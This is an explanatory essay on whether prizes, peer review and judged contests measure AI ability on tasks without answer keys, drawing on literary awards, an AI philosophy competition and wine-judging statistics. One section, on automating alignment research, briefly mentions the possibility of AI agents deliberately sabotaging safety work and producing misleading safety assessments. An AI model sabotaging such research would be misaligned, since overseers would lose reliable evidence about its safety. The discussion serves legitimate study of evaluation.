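# Can human-judged competitions measure what AI systems can do on tasks with no answer key?

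## Why use a prize to measure what an AI can do?

In a human-judged competition, people score or rank entries, and the best ones receive a prize, a place or publication. Examples include literary prizes, essay contests, art shows and scientific conferences where reviewers choose which papers to accept. The judges whose scores combine into one result form the panel. These competitions were created to reward people. In the last few years, AI systems have produced some of the winning entries, with varying amounts of human help, and people have begun to cite the results as evidence of what the systems can do.

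People use prizes to measure what an AI can do mostly because they have no better way to measure some abilities. AI developers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a known way of grading the answers. Benchmarks work for algebra, but not for tasks like writing a short story, which have no answer key.

### Checkable work and judged work

An unverifiable task is one whose result people have to judge for quality because nobody can check it against an answer key, a proof checker, a test suite or a prompt real-world outcome. Examples include writing a philosophy essay, a short story or a proposal for a new direction in research. Other tasks have results that can be checked. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A test suite runs code on sample inputs and compares the results with the right ones.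 A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be checked the next day.

Some tasks have no answer key because the goal itself is unclear, as with writing a good story. Others have a clear goal but are hard to check. A research direction should lead to discoveries, for example, but it may take fifteen years to find out whether it did. A lot of real work combines parts that can be checked with parts that are hard or impossible to check. A change to a program can pass every test and still leave code that is hard for the next engineer to work with, and an essay in ethics can contain a derivation that a logician could check line by line but that rests on a premise no one can check.

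AI systems are now exceptionally good at mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked. This ability may carry over to tasks with no answer key, but there are specific reasons why it might not.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. A proof checker can score millions of attempts at almost no cost, and it accepts any correct proof, regardless of style. For a story, the score has to come from a reader, or from a second model that imitates readers, so the first model learns what those readers like.

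Checkers also help when a model is answering a question. If a model solves a hard problem on 1 attempt in 100, then in 500 attempts it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent, and a proof checker automatically picks out the correct attempt. If the same model writes a very good philosophy essay 1 time in 100, then 500 attempts will almost certainly include a very good essay, but somebody still has to find it. Choosing at random gives a 1 in 100 chance of picking a very good one, and doing better depends on the chooser's taste, whether or not the chooser is a person.

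Benchmarks also tend to leave out tasks that are expensive to grade, so the record of AI progress mostly covers work where a model can check how well it is doing. Engineers who build software evaluations have the impression that models do worse when humans grade the work by hand. This evidence is anecdotal, but it points in the expected direction.

However, people who are good at finding gaps in proofs have an advantage in finding gaps in arguments about free will, and the same could hold for models. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives reasons to think AI could be good at philosophy. But according to the post, the biggest part of the challenge is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, which makes it less clear how an AI system would come to know them.

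### Handing over research that has no answer key

Some researchers propose to give AI systems a growing share of scientific work, including alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Measuring what AI systems can do on tasks with no answer key therefore matters to more people than the publishers and teachers who deal with stories and essays.

The argument for automating alignment research is largely about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops: capable AI systems can speed up the building of more capable ones, and they can speed up the work of keeping such systems safe. If AI labour drives capability while safety work depends on slow and scarce human researchers, he expects the humans to run out of time unless developers hold back considerably. He therefore sets an intermediate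 target called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), adapting a phrase from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks it is easier to build than a safe superintelligence and would greatly help in building one.

People would need to tell good alignment research from bad to know that they had hit the target. Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, which includes much of the research that makes AI more capable, people mainly check whether a clear metric improved. In "normal science" they ask whether the hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is right. He puts a lot of alignment research here and is fairly hopeful about it, because humanity has a decent record of evaluating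 such work. The remaining category is "conceptual research", where people can't rely mainly on experiment or formal proof and have to rely on "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, fields with a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Parts of alignment research are also conceptual. For example, an experiment can show how often a model lies in a given test, but people have to argue about whether that test covers the situations worth worrying about.

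Carlsmith advises automating the empirical research first, then using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. That order seems sensible, but someone must still eventually judge whether a piece of conceptual research is any good, and that evaluator is in much the same position as a prize judge. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and a prize is close to a pure case of evaluating outputs. Evaluators can use AI help, but he doubts that this would let average crowd workers assess new research in string theory, so the choice of judges still matters.

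Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that the plan could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if no AI agent deliberately sabotages the work, and that developers might then unintentionally deploy a misaligned system. Their reason is that alignment research contains many hard-to-supervise "fuzzy" tasks. A judge who sees only the finished argument may find a compelling mistake as convincing as the truth.

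Philosophy is a convenient stand-in for other tasks with no answer key, but AI systems' ability to do it also matters in itself. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) starts from the idea that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. If so, it would be useful to know how good they are at philosophy.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

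The philosophers Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, and Elliott Thornley have set up a contest to gauge AI's philosophical abilities. Justin Weinberg's *A Request from an AI* (2026) quotes the aim of doing this in a way "transparent to the philosophical community". Forethought Research, which published the Bentham's Bulldog piece, is funding the contest.

Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. The essays had to be "primarily AI-generated", with some human guidance allowed, and each needed a methodology report explaining how the entrant produced it. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January 2027. They promised to add more judges to the initial twelve: Herman Cappelen, David Chalmers, Cian Dorr, Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson, Hilary Greaves, Daniel Greco, John Hawthorne,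 Matthew Mandelkern, Jake Nebel, Rachel Sterken and Christian Tarsney. The top three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The judges can divide a further $5,000 among creative methodologies as they see fit, so nearly half of the prize money rewards how entrants got the models to produce philosophy.

An autonomous AI agent could enter too, provided that a "human custodian" gave a real name and email address. The custodian could handle the submission and correspondence without counting as the philosophical author. On 1 October Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, received an email from an AI agent under the name Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and had no human to submit it. He first asked whether someone was playing a prank on him, and he never quite ruled it out. When he wrote back to ask what was wrong with the custodian rule, the agent replied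 that the competition's results could show only "what an AI does when a human vouches". Weinberg found the complaint muddled, and it is muddled as a complaint about fairness, but it has some merit as a point about measurement. The cap of three applies only to essays submitted, so an entrant could generate two hundred drafts and send in the best three, doing by hand the sorting that a proof checker does in mathematics.

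Other prizes are starting to accept AI-assisted philosophy. The Marc Sanders Foundation will run a one-time pilot prize in the philosophy of mind in 2027. Entrants must remove any sign of whether they used AI and, if so, which model (Weinberg, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, 2026).

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter wrote that he was "pretty ambivalent" about the Thornley and Goodsell contest in *AI Philosophy Competition*, a post on his widely read blog, Leiter Reports. He thought the judges were good but skewed towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, "where one might expect LLMs to do better" (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots). He could imagine the judges deciding that the essays were not very good. He could also imagine them finding AI-assisted formal epistemology, which studies belief and evidence using logic and probability, as good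 as work done without AI, in which case, he joked, departments could stop hiring formal epistemologists.

Technical philosophy is the part of philosophy closest to mathematics, and a competent reader can check whether a fair amount of a technical paper is right. If the winning essays are technical, the contest may have measured an ability that AI systems were already known to have. Entrants could write on anything, and judges with technical interests can still admire an essay on friendship, but an entrant who looked up the judges beforehand would have had a reason to submit a technical essay.

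### What a win could be evidence for

People also use prizes as standards in arguments about AI when no contest takes place. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Three of the tasks are to produce books of Pulitzer calibre, screenplays of Oscar calibre and scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre, all with little or no human involvement. Because the standard is "calibre", a book could qualify without winning a Pulitzer if it were agreed to be as good as the books that win one.

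That is a much bigger claim than the one a judge makes in giving an essay first place. A win might support any of these:

- this entry is good;
- this system is reliably good at the task;
- this system matches or beats humans at the task.

Suppose an essay wins the AI Philosophy Competition and its methodology report names a single model. The judges have read the essay, so their verdict is direct evidence of its quality. But whether the model reliably writes good essays depends on its other essays, which the judges may never have seen. If forty entrants used the same model and thirty-nine of them did badly, or if the winner discarded two hundred drafts, the prize went to the best of many mostly mediocre essays. Comparing the model with humans also requires a human baseline, meaning human work on the same task, under stated conditions, which the panel judges alongside the AI's. This competition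 has none, since every essay in it is supposed to be primarily AI-generated. Philosophers who have refereed hundreds of papers can compare the essays with human work from memory, which provides some evidence, but they know that they are reading AI-generated essays.

Each of these claims also leans on the scores themselves, which can mislead in more than one way.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if judges scored the same entries again. It ranges from 0, when the variation is all chance, to 1, when chance plays no part. Variation here is measured as variance, the square of the standard deviation. In an essay contest marked out of 100, lasting differences between the essays might have a standard deviation of 6 points, and luck, such as a judge's mood, might add independent variation with a standard deviation of 8. The variances are 36 and 64, so reliability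 is 36/(36 + 64) = 0.36. If the essays were judged again, one that first scored 10 points above the average would be expected to score only about 3.6 points above it.

Judge bias is a consistent shift in scores caused by something other than the quality being judged. If every judge unknowingly adds 5 points to any essay over 4,000 words, a long essay worth 70 beats a short one worth 73. Adding more judges with the same habit doesn't correct the order, because the bias doesn't average out. The bias doesn't lower reliability either, because a second panel with the same habit would make the same mistake.

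A score is valid if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. A written driving test can be repeatable and fair without showing whether the candidate can park. Similarly, a philosophy panel might consistently and fairly reward clean argument in a short essay, on a topic that the entrant chose because the model handled it well. But someone deciding whether to trust an AI system with conceptual safety research wants to know how it does on questions that no entrant would have picked.

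## What have AI systems won, and how much of the work was theirs?

Stories and poems made with AI have won prizes in at least half a dozen countries, and a few papers by AI systems have passed peer review. The AI's share of the winning work ranges from a single invented name to nearly every word. That share was tiny in the most prestigious wins. When it was large, the standard was usually low or a person had done a lot to guide the AI and to select and correct its output.

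### The contest at UC Santa Barbara

One small contest is much better documented than the rest. In the spring of 2024, a research centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) invited students to enter short stories written by a person, by AI or by both, for a prize of $700. Park (2026), the head judge, describes the contest in *Creative Writing and AI*. The other two judges were Stephen Rachman, a scholar of American literature at Michigan State, and Matthew Reynolds, a novelist and professor of English at Oxford. Each entrant explained in a separate file how they had made their story, and the judges learned what was in the files only after choosing the winner. All three read the stories and made notes independently, then met to add up their scores.

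Of the 41 stories entered, 16 were by people alone, 4 by AI alone and 21 by people working with AI. One of the stories by people working with AI won. The four by AI alone all scored in the middle of the range.

The winner, "Stargazers" by Rachel Chang, has a robot narrator. Chang asked a chatbot what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built the plot from the answers. She wrote a draft in a mixture of Chinese and English, had Claude 3 Sonnet (a model from the AI company Anthropic) translate it all into English, and revised the result. Claude also filled out the scenery and described the robot's changes of mood in a suitably mechanical tone. Claude therefore produced much of the English wording, but there is no way to divide the judges' score between it and Chang, because nobody knows how the story would have done if she had translated it herself.

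The win is weak evidence that working with AI helps. More than half the entries were mixed, so a winner picked at random would more likely than not have been mixed too. Entrants also chose their own category. Chang was taking a course that taught prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to a model, and more motivated or capable students may have been more likely to work with AI.

The four machine-only stories all placed in "the middle" of the ranking. If that means the middle half, four stories drawn at random would all land there only about 6 per cent of the time, so these four may have been unusually even in quality. One of them, "Echoes of Steel and Flesh", took the student who generated it less than an hour, the shortest option on the form. Most entrants had been writing creatively for under a year. This suggests that the models of early 2024 could quickly match a typical novice,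 and that none of the four stories came close to winning. Models have improved a great deal since then.

All three expert judges also felt certain that AI had contributed heavily to "Being Ashore is a Trap", an odd story about sea creatures. Its author, MingXin Du, had used no AI and spent between 15 and 30 hours on it. Park concludes that telling human from machine writing is "virtually impossible". One mistake can't establish that, and measuring the judges' accuracy would require their guesses about all 41 stories.

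### Prizes with acknowledged AI use

*Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list on James Yu's website, collects literary awards for work whose author used AI or was suspected of using it. It covers every case in the table below except the 2026 Goncourt Prize, France's top literary award. The winner, Philippe Jaenada, talked about his use of AI on the radio the day after he won, according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026).

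| Prize | What the AI did | Did the judges know? | Entries and awards | How the AI use came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu youth science fiction contest, 2023 (Shen Yang) | Title, prose, illustrations and pen name | No, the organiser hid it | About 200 entries, 90 awards | The organiser had invited the experiment |
| Akutagawa Prize, 2024 (Rie Kudan) | Material for about 1 page of 143 | Unclear | Won the prize | Kudan said so |
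| UCSB contest, 2024 (Rachel Chang) | Seed of the story, translation, some description | No | 41 entries, 1 story prize | Entrants' own files |
| AlphaPolis Fantasy Novel Awards, 2025 | A large majority of the text | Unclear | Won Grand Prize and Reader's Choice | The author said so |
| Hoshi Award, 2026 | Anything from one invented name to a rough draft | Unclear, but the rules allowed AI | 2,107 entries, 4 general-division winners | Organisers' count and authors' accounts |
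| Goncourt Prize, 2026 (Philippe Jaenada) | A few limited uses | Unclear | Won the prize | Jaenada said so |

We can learn little about AI's abilities from the two most famous prizes here. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa, Japan's best-known award for newer fiction writers, with the novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She first guessed that about 5 per cent of it involved ChatGPT, then revised that to about one page, less than 1 per cent of the book, so the judges who admired the novel were admiring Kudan's writing. She had consulted ChatGPT for the replies of an AI in the story, which were meant to sound like a chatbot's.

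Jaenada's case is similar. *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt* (Schwartz, 2026) lists three uses of ChatGPT in his book: a hidden sentence, a reply that Jaenada mocks, and some technical help. *Polémique au Goncourt* (Blick, 2026) reports that he denies using AI on any large scale and calls his use limited and playful.

AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher of web novels, gave the Grand Prize in its 2025 fantasy awards to a novel whose author said that AI had generated a large majority of the text. The novel also won the Reader's Choice award. AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and a planned manga adaptation and changed its rules, although there is no confirmation that it formally revoked either award. Winning both awards probably makes this the strongest literary win so far for mostly generated text. How much credit the model deserves depends on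 how many other entries the novel beat and how much the author chose and rewrote.

### How hard was it to win?

Reports of AI prizes often leave out the base rate of winning, which is the share of all entries that win something. That rate can change what a result means.

Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, entered a story called "The Land of Machine Memories" in a 2023 contest for popular science and science fiction. AI generated everything, including the author's name, over 66 rounds of prompting. The story was one of 18 that won second prize, and about 90 of the roughly 200 entries received an award of some kind. An association in Jiangsu province ran the contest, although people often describe the prize as a national literary award.

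Second prize was harder to get than that, since only about 9 per cent of entries received one. Even allowing for the stories that won first prize, Shen's story probably ranked in the top fifth. The judges didn't know that AI was involved, so its novelty can't have influenced them. The result is decent evidence that a person working patiently with a 2023 model could produce a better story than most entrants to a broad regional contest. That is respectable, but a much smaller achievement than winning a national prize.

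The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a Japanese prize named after a science fiction writer, openly accepts AI-assisted stories and publishes unusually useful figures. In 2026 the organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, and said that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. Suppose that AI-assisted stories were no better and no worse than the others, so that each winner had a probability *p* = 491/2,107 ≈ 0.233 of being AI-assisted. The probability of at least three AI-assisted winners out of four is then

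4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ ≈ 0.039 + 0.003 ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 per cent. At first sight, then, the AI-assisted entries did better than luck would easily explain.

That number is less reliable than it looks. The winners come from the general division, but the 491 may cover every division of the award. If writers in the general division used AI more than the rest, the result is less surprising. If 35 per cent of them used it, three or more of the four winners would be AI users about 13 per cent of the time by chance. People are also more likely to notice contests where AI did well, and a result this lopsided would turn up about once in 25 contests even if AI made no difference.

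The result also depends on what counts as using AI. AI apparently contributed only the name of a fictional disease to "Genome Tower", which won the Grand Prix. If that story is counted as human-written, two AI-assisted winners remain, and chance alone would produce two or more about 23 per cent of the time. This correction is too harsh, because some of the losing entries among the 491 presumably used AI just as lightly and should be reclassified too. The Hoshi figures are a reason to suspect that AI assistance helped, or that better writers were more willing to use it, but they can't show which.

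A list of AI wins leaves out the AI-assisted entries that lost, and contest organisers rarely count those. The list therefore doesn't show whether three wins came from 10 entries or 10,000.

### Choosing and correcting

The other two AI-assisted winners at the 2026 Hoshi award used AI more heavily. En Shijima said that working with it felt more like "choosing" than "writing". Rino Takinouchi began with material from ChatGPT, then fixed confused pronouns, dated phrases and broken logic, replaced the title and the ending, and added material about the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. The judges assessed the story after these repairs, and ChatGPT's version, with its broken logic, would have been unlikely to win.

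Choosing among a model's outputs can matter more than repairing them. If 40 people each enter one story in a contest, and a model's stories are as good as theirs on average and equally variable, a story picked at random from the model's output has a 1 in 41 chance of being the best, or about 2 per cent. Now suppose the person using the model generates 100 stories and can reliably pick out the best one. They win whenever the best of all 140 stories is one of their 100, which happens 100/140, or about 71 per cent, of the time, even though the model is no better. Real people can't pick the best story with certainty, so the advantage would be smaller in practice, but an entrant with decent taste and some spare time could still gain a lot.

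In 2021, a collection of poems generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, won a Slovak award for the year's best original book of poetry. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained the model on 2,108 Slovak works, selected and lightly edited its poems, and published them under the name Liza Gennart. GPT-2 was a weak model that struggled to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Its poems may have won anyway because a poem can be short and still work despite some incoherence, and because the two editors could discard everything that didn't work.

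Generating many stories doesn't always help, though. In 2022, Kamome Ashizawa became the first author to win a Hoshi prize with an AI-assisted story. Ashizawa made 101 stories in three weeks, and AI produced most of the text of 100 of them. The winner was the other story, which Ashizawa mostly wrote without AI. Someone who heard only that an author had made 101 stories with AI and won a prize would probably overestimate how much of the winning story AI wrote.

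Whether a person choosing among the AI's outputs should count against it depends on what one wants to know. A publisher with good editors might only care whether a model occasionally produces something excellent. A laboratory that wants to hand over conceptual research needs to know how the model does when nobody can pick out its best answer, so the result must exclude the effect of human selection. If the system sorts its own drafts and discards the bad ones, that selection is part of its ability and should be credited to it.

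Telling these cases apart requires the prompts, the number of drafts, and the text before and after editing. A new French award for AI-written fiction, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, requires entrants to submit their prompts and describe their process. That would make its winners more informative about AI than most of those in the table. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, calls the award "a dispiriting provocation", and many writers would agree.

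### Accusations in 2026

In the cases discussed so far, the authors or organisers have acknowledged the AI use. In three other prominent cases, all in 2026, the winners denied that AI had written their work, and the outcomes differ.

Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the magazine *Granta* published it in May. Readers soon accused Nazir of generating it with AI. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) recounts that a check of every winning story since 2012 with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged Nazir's story and stories by two other writers as involving at least some AI. Kejera, who was shortlisted for the prize in 2020, considers such detectors unreliable but thought the suspicion at least plausible because Nazir had publicly praised large language models. The Commonwealth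 Foundation investigated and said it was satisfied that Nazir had used no AI. It named him the overall winner at the end of June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). *Granta* decided to stop entering publishing partnerships in which it has no editorial control.

In October, the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing went to "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza. *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had classified all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another writer's poem. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Kundizeza denied this and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. The organisers interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined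 the metadata of his drafts. On 11 November, the Caine Prize announced that it had found four successive drafts, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and no evidence of generative AI. The award stands, and from 2027 the prize will require publishers and shortlisted writers to make declarations about AI.

The case of Thélyson Orélien remains unresolved. His novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a prize run by a French bookselling chain, and accusations of AI use began the same day. 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported in September that AI detectors had given contradictory results and that both of his publishers stood by him. The Goncourt jury had longlisted the book, but it came off the list after the allegations. On 21 October one of the publishers, Les Éditions du Boréal in Canada, cut ties with him after an outside review reportedly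 found signs of AI in the metadata of his working documents. Boréal said it still did not know how much AI he had used. After the break, Orélien repeated in RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) that he wrote the book himself. He says he used AI for research, and he has admitted to plagiarism in earlier work.

None of these three prizes should count as evidence of what AI can do. The organisers cleared Nazir and Kundizeza, and even if Boréal is right about Orélien, nobody knows which sentences, if any, a model wrote. In the Caine and Fnac cases, the history of the author's files seems to have mattered more than any detector result, which is reasonable because a detector analyses only the finished text.

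Contests that forbid AI give entrants a reason to hide it, so some wins that relied heavily on AI have probably gone unnoticed. In 2024 a poetry competition for migrant workers in Singapore announced eight winners, then withdrew the whole list after the organisers concluded that three of the winning entries were AI-generated. If they were right, AI poems did very well against human ones with judges who were not looking for them. But the organisers relied partly on detection software, so it is uncertain whether AI generated those poems.

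### Papers that got past referees

Some AI developers have submitted their systems' work to scientific referees as a test. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built one such system, The AI Scientist, with academic collaborators. Users give it a broad topic, and it surveys the literature, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews its own drafts. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers accepted one, and all three were later withdrawn as a matter of course.

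People supplied only the general topic, and the system did the rest in about 15 hours for about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. The bar for acceptance was also low. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who was not involved, put the workshop's acceptance rate at 70 per cent and said a mediocre graduate student could do as well.

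The arithmetic supports Schneider. If each paper had an independent 70 per cent chance of acceptance, a typical author submitting three would have at least one accepted about 97 per cent of the time and would average 2.1 acceptances. The author would have one or none accepted about 22 per cent of the time. One out of three is therefore a slightly poor result for this workshop, though three papers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, one of the system's creators, called the papers "okay but not great". Their faults included invented references and duplicated figures. The test did show that a system could carry out the whole process and produce a paper that reviewers would accept, which was new at the time.

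The company Intology says that its system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a major conference on language technology. Conferences generally hold papers in their main proceedings to a stricter standard than workshop papers. However, people verified Zochi's results before submission and handled the correspondence with the reviewers. If those people would have held back a paper with faulty results, they helped select what was submitted, and a success rate would have to include any papers that they held back or that reviewers rejected.

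The closest case to the AI Philosophy Competition is an article written mostly by Claude and knowingly published by *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein says he worked with Claude like "a heavy-handed supervisor" with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts. He is the only listed author, and the acknowledgments mention Claude.

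This journal is much harder to publish in than a workshop, and the article is good evidence that Claude can do a large part of the work of writing publishable philosophy. It is weaker evidence that Claude can do philosophy, because Goldstein came up with the thesis and found at least some of the flaws in the argument, which are among the hardest parts of the job. The journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, also described the publication as an experiment, and editors who see a paper that way have a reason to publish it besides its quality.

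The journal has since banned AI-authored content. According to its new policy, quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are many other ways to do the first but few to do the second. An article like Goldstein's makes either collaborator's talent harder to identify. Readers can judge whether the argument works, but they can't tell from the article how good a philosopher Claude would be with a less able supervisor or with none.

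## Do expert judges agree with themselves? The evidence from wine

A prize usually depends on opinions that a few people formed on one occasion. Whether they would pick the same winner on another day depends partly on within-judge consistency, which is how closely one judge's scores match when the judge unknowingly scores the same work twice. Inter-judge agreement is how closely different judges' scores for the same work match. Two judges may disagree because they value different things, and both may have good reasons. But if one judge gives the same work two very different scores, at least one of those scores is a poor guide even to that judge's own opinion.

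The cleanest way to measure a judge's own noise is to give the judge the same work more than once without saying so, which is called a blind replicate. This is easier with wine than with essays, because readers usually notice a repeated essay. The organizers of a tasting can pour three glasses from one bottle, number them as different wines and serve them among others. Any difference between the three scores comes from the judge or from the conditions of the tasting, such as which wine came before.

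### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who had taught oceanography and statistics, owned a small winery in northern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, he decided to study wine competitions after his own wines won at some and got nothing at others. The California State Fair let him test its judges.

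*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers the years 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a series of 30 wines that included three glasses from the same bottle. About 10 per cent of the judges scored all three glasses within a single medal group, such as silver. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave one glass a bronze and another a gold. Most judges fell in between. The NZ Herald gives the example of a judge who scores a wine at 90, then at 86 a few minutes later, and then at 94.

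Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on every panel. This method splits the variation in scores into parts, such as differences between the wines and between the judges, and tests whether each part is bigger than chance would explain. Only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the wine.

The judges who were most consistent in one year were generally ordinary in other years, so inviting only them back would probably not solve the problem. This pattern is what would happen if most of them had been lucky. Suppose 70 judges are equally skilled and each has a 10 per cent chance of looking consistent in any given year. About 7 will look consistent this year, and on average only 0.7 of those 7 will look consistent again next year.

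### Gold at one competition, nothing at another

Hodgson (2009) then compared competitions with each other in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, using results for more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions, 47 per cent won a gold medal, and 84 per cent of those gold-medal wines received no award from another competition.

The 84 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to win nothing. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that among wines with at least one gold from five competitions, about 75 per cent won nothing at one or more of the others. If such a wine has an independent probability *q* of winning nothing at each of the other four, then 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.75, so *q* is about 0.29. Gold medallists could therefore win some kind of medal at about 71 per cent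 of their other competitions and still produce the 75 per cent figure.

The number of repeated golds is better evidence. If gold medals followed quality, they would cluster, with the best wines winning several and most wines winning none. If every wine instead entered exactly four competitions and had a 15 per cent chance of gold at each, regardless of quality, about 48 per cent would win at least one gold and about 11 per cent would win two or more. Clustering would raise the second figure. Hodgson found no such clustering in the real results, where winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another.

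Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, called the conclusion that everything is chance "hogwash". He was right that the data don't prove it. The judges at one competition might consistently like heavy wines while those at another like light ones, and Hodgson himself raised the possibility that wineries had sent different samples to different competitions. Joe Roberts, a wine educator and blogger, objected that Hodgson had lumped good and bad competitions together. The objection is logically sound, because if one of the 13 competitions tracked quality perfectly and the other 12 gave out medals at random, its golds would still be independent of theirs. But, as Roberts admitted, a buyer would have no way of knowing which competition to trust.

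None of these objections applies to the State Fair replicates, where the same judge scored wine from the same bottle in the same flight.

### Wine compared with other fields

In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012), Robert Ashton compared wine judges with professionals in other fields. The average correlation between a wine judge's repeated scores was about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlation between different judges' scores was about 0.34. Both figures were lower than in the other fields.

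How consistently judges score the same wine limits how closely they can agree with each other. If two judges had identical tastes but each judge's repeat scores correlated at only 0.5, the two judges' scores would correlate with each other at only about 0.5. Dividing the actual correlation between judges by this ceiling gives 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, a rough estimate of how closely their underlying tastes match. Wine judges' tastes therefore seem more alike than their scores, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from each judge's own inconsistency.

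Comparing correlations across fields requires care, because they depend on how much the cases differ as well as on how noisy the judges are. Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the real differences between the wines also have a standard deviation of 4, the judge's repeated scores will correlate at 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5. If the wines' standard deviation is 8, the correlation rises to 64/(64 + 16) = 0.8, though the judge is equally noisy. Wineries pay to enter competitions and presumably leave out wines they think are hopeless, which would narrow the differences between entries. Some of the gap between wine judges and other professionals may therefore reflect the cases they judged.

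### A score as one random draw

Jeffrey Bodington, an analyst in San Francisco, has studied the consequences of this noise for more than a decade. He assumes that a judge could give the same wine a range of scores, some more likely than others, and treats each actual score as one draw from that hidden distribution. Competitions normally collect only one draw per judge for each wine. In *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (2017), he uses blind replicates to argue that awards based on the average of each hidden distribution would differ from the awards that competitions actually give.

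Bodington (2024), in *Context and cross-section data improve analyses of wine ratings*, gives an example from a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, where one judge scored the same Pinotage at 70, 75 and 80. Bodington estimates that the judge had only about a 2 per cent chance of giving exactly 70, so that score alone would be a poor guide to the judge's opinion. He can estimate the distribution of scores the judge might have given from a single score by adding information about how the judge's scores relate to those of other judges. This cuts the error by more than 99 per cent compared with treating the score as exact, but almost any estimate that allows for uncertainty would also do far better than that baseline.

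Bodington thinks wine scores carry some information. In *Rate the Raters* (2021), he examined 54 judges who had scored 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' scores correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' scores, but about 10 per cent of judges gave scores indistinguishable from random ones. He has since argued that competitions shouldn't let such judges influence the result. However, this test measures agreement with other judges, so a judge with consistent but unusual taste could also fail it.

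Bodington (2023) reports in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* that the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.7 for most pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair. Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 agree much more than they would by chance, but they can still often disagree about the winners. If scores follow a normal distribution, a wine in one judge's top tenth will be in the other's top tenth only about 32 per cent of the time at that correlation, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

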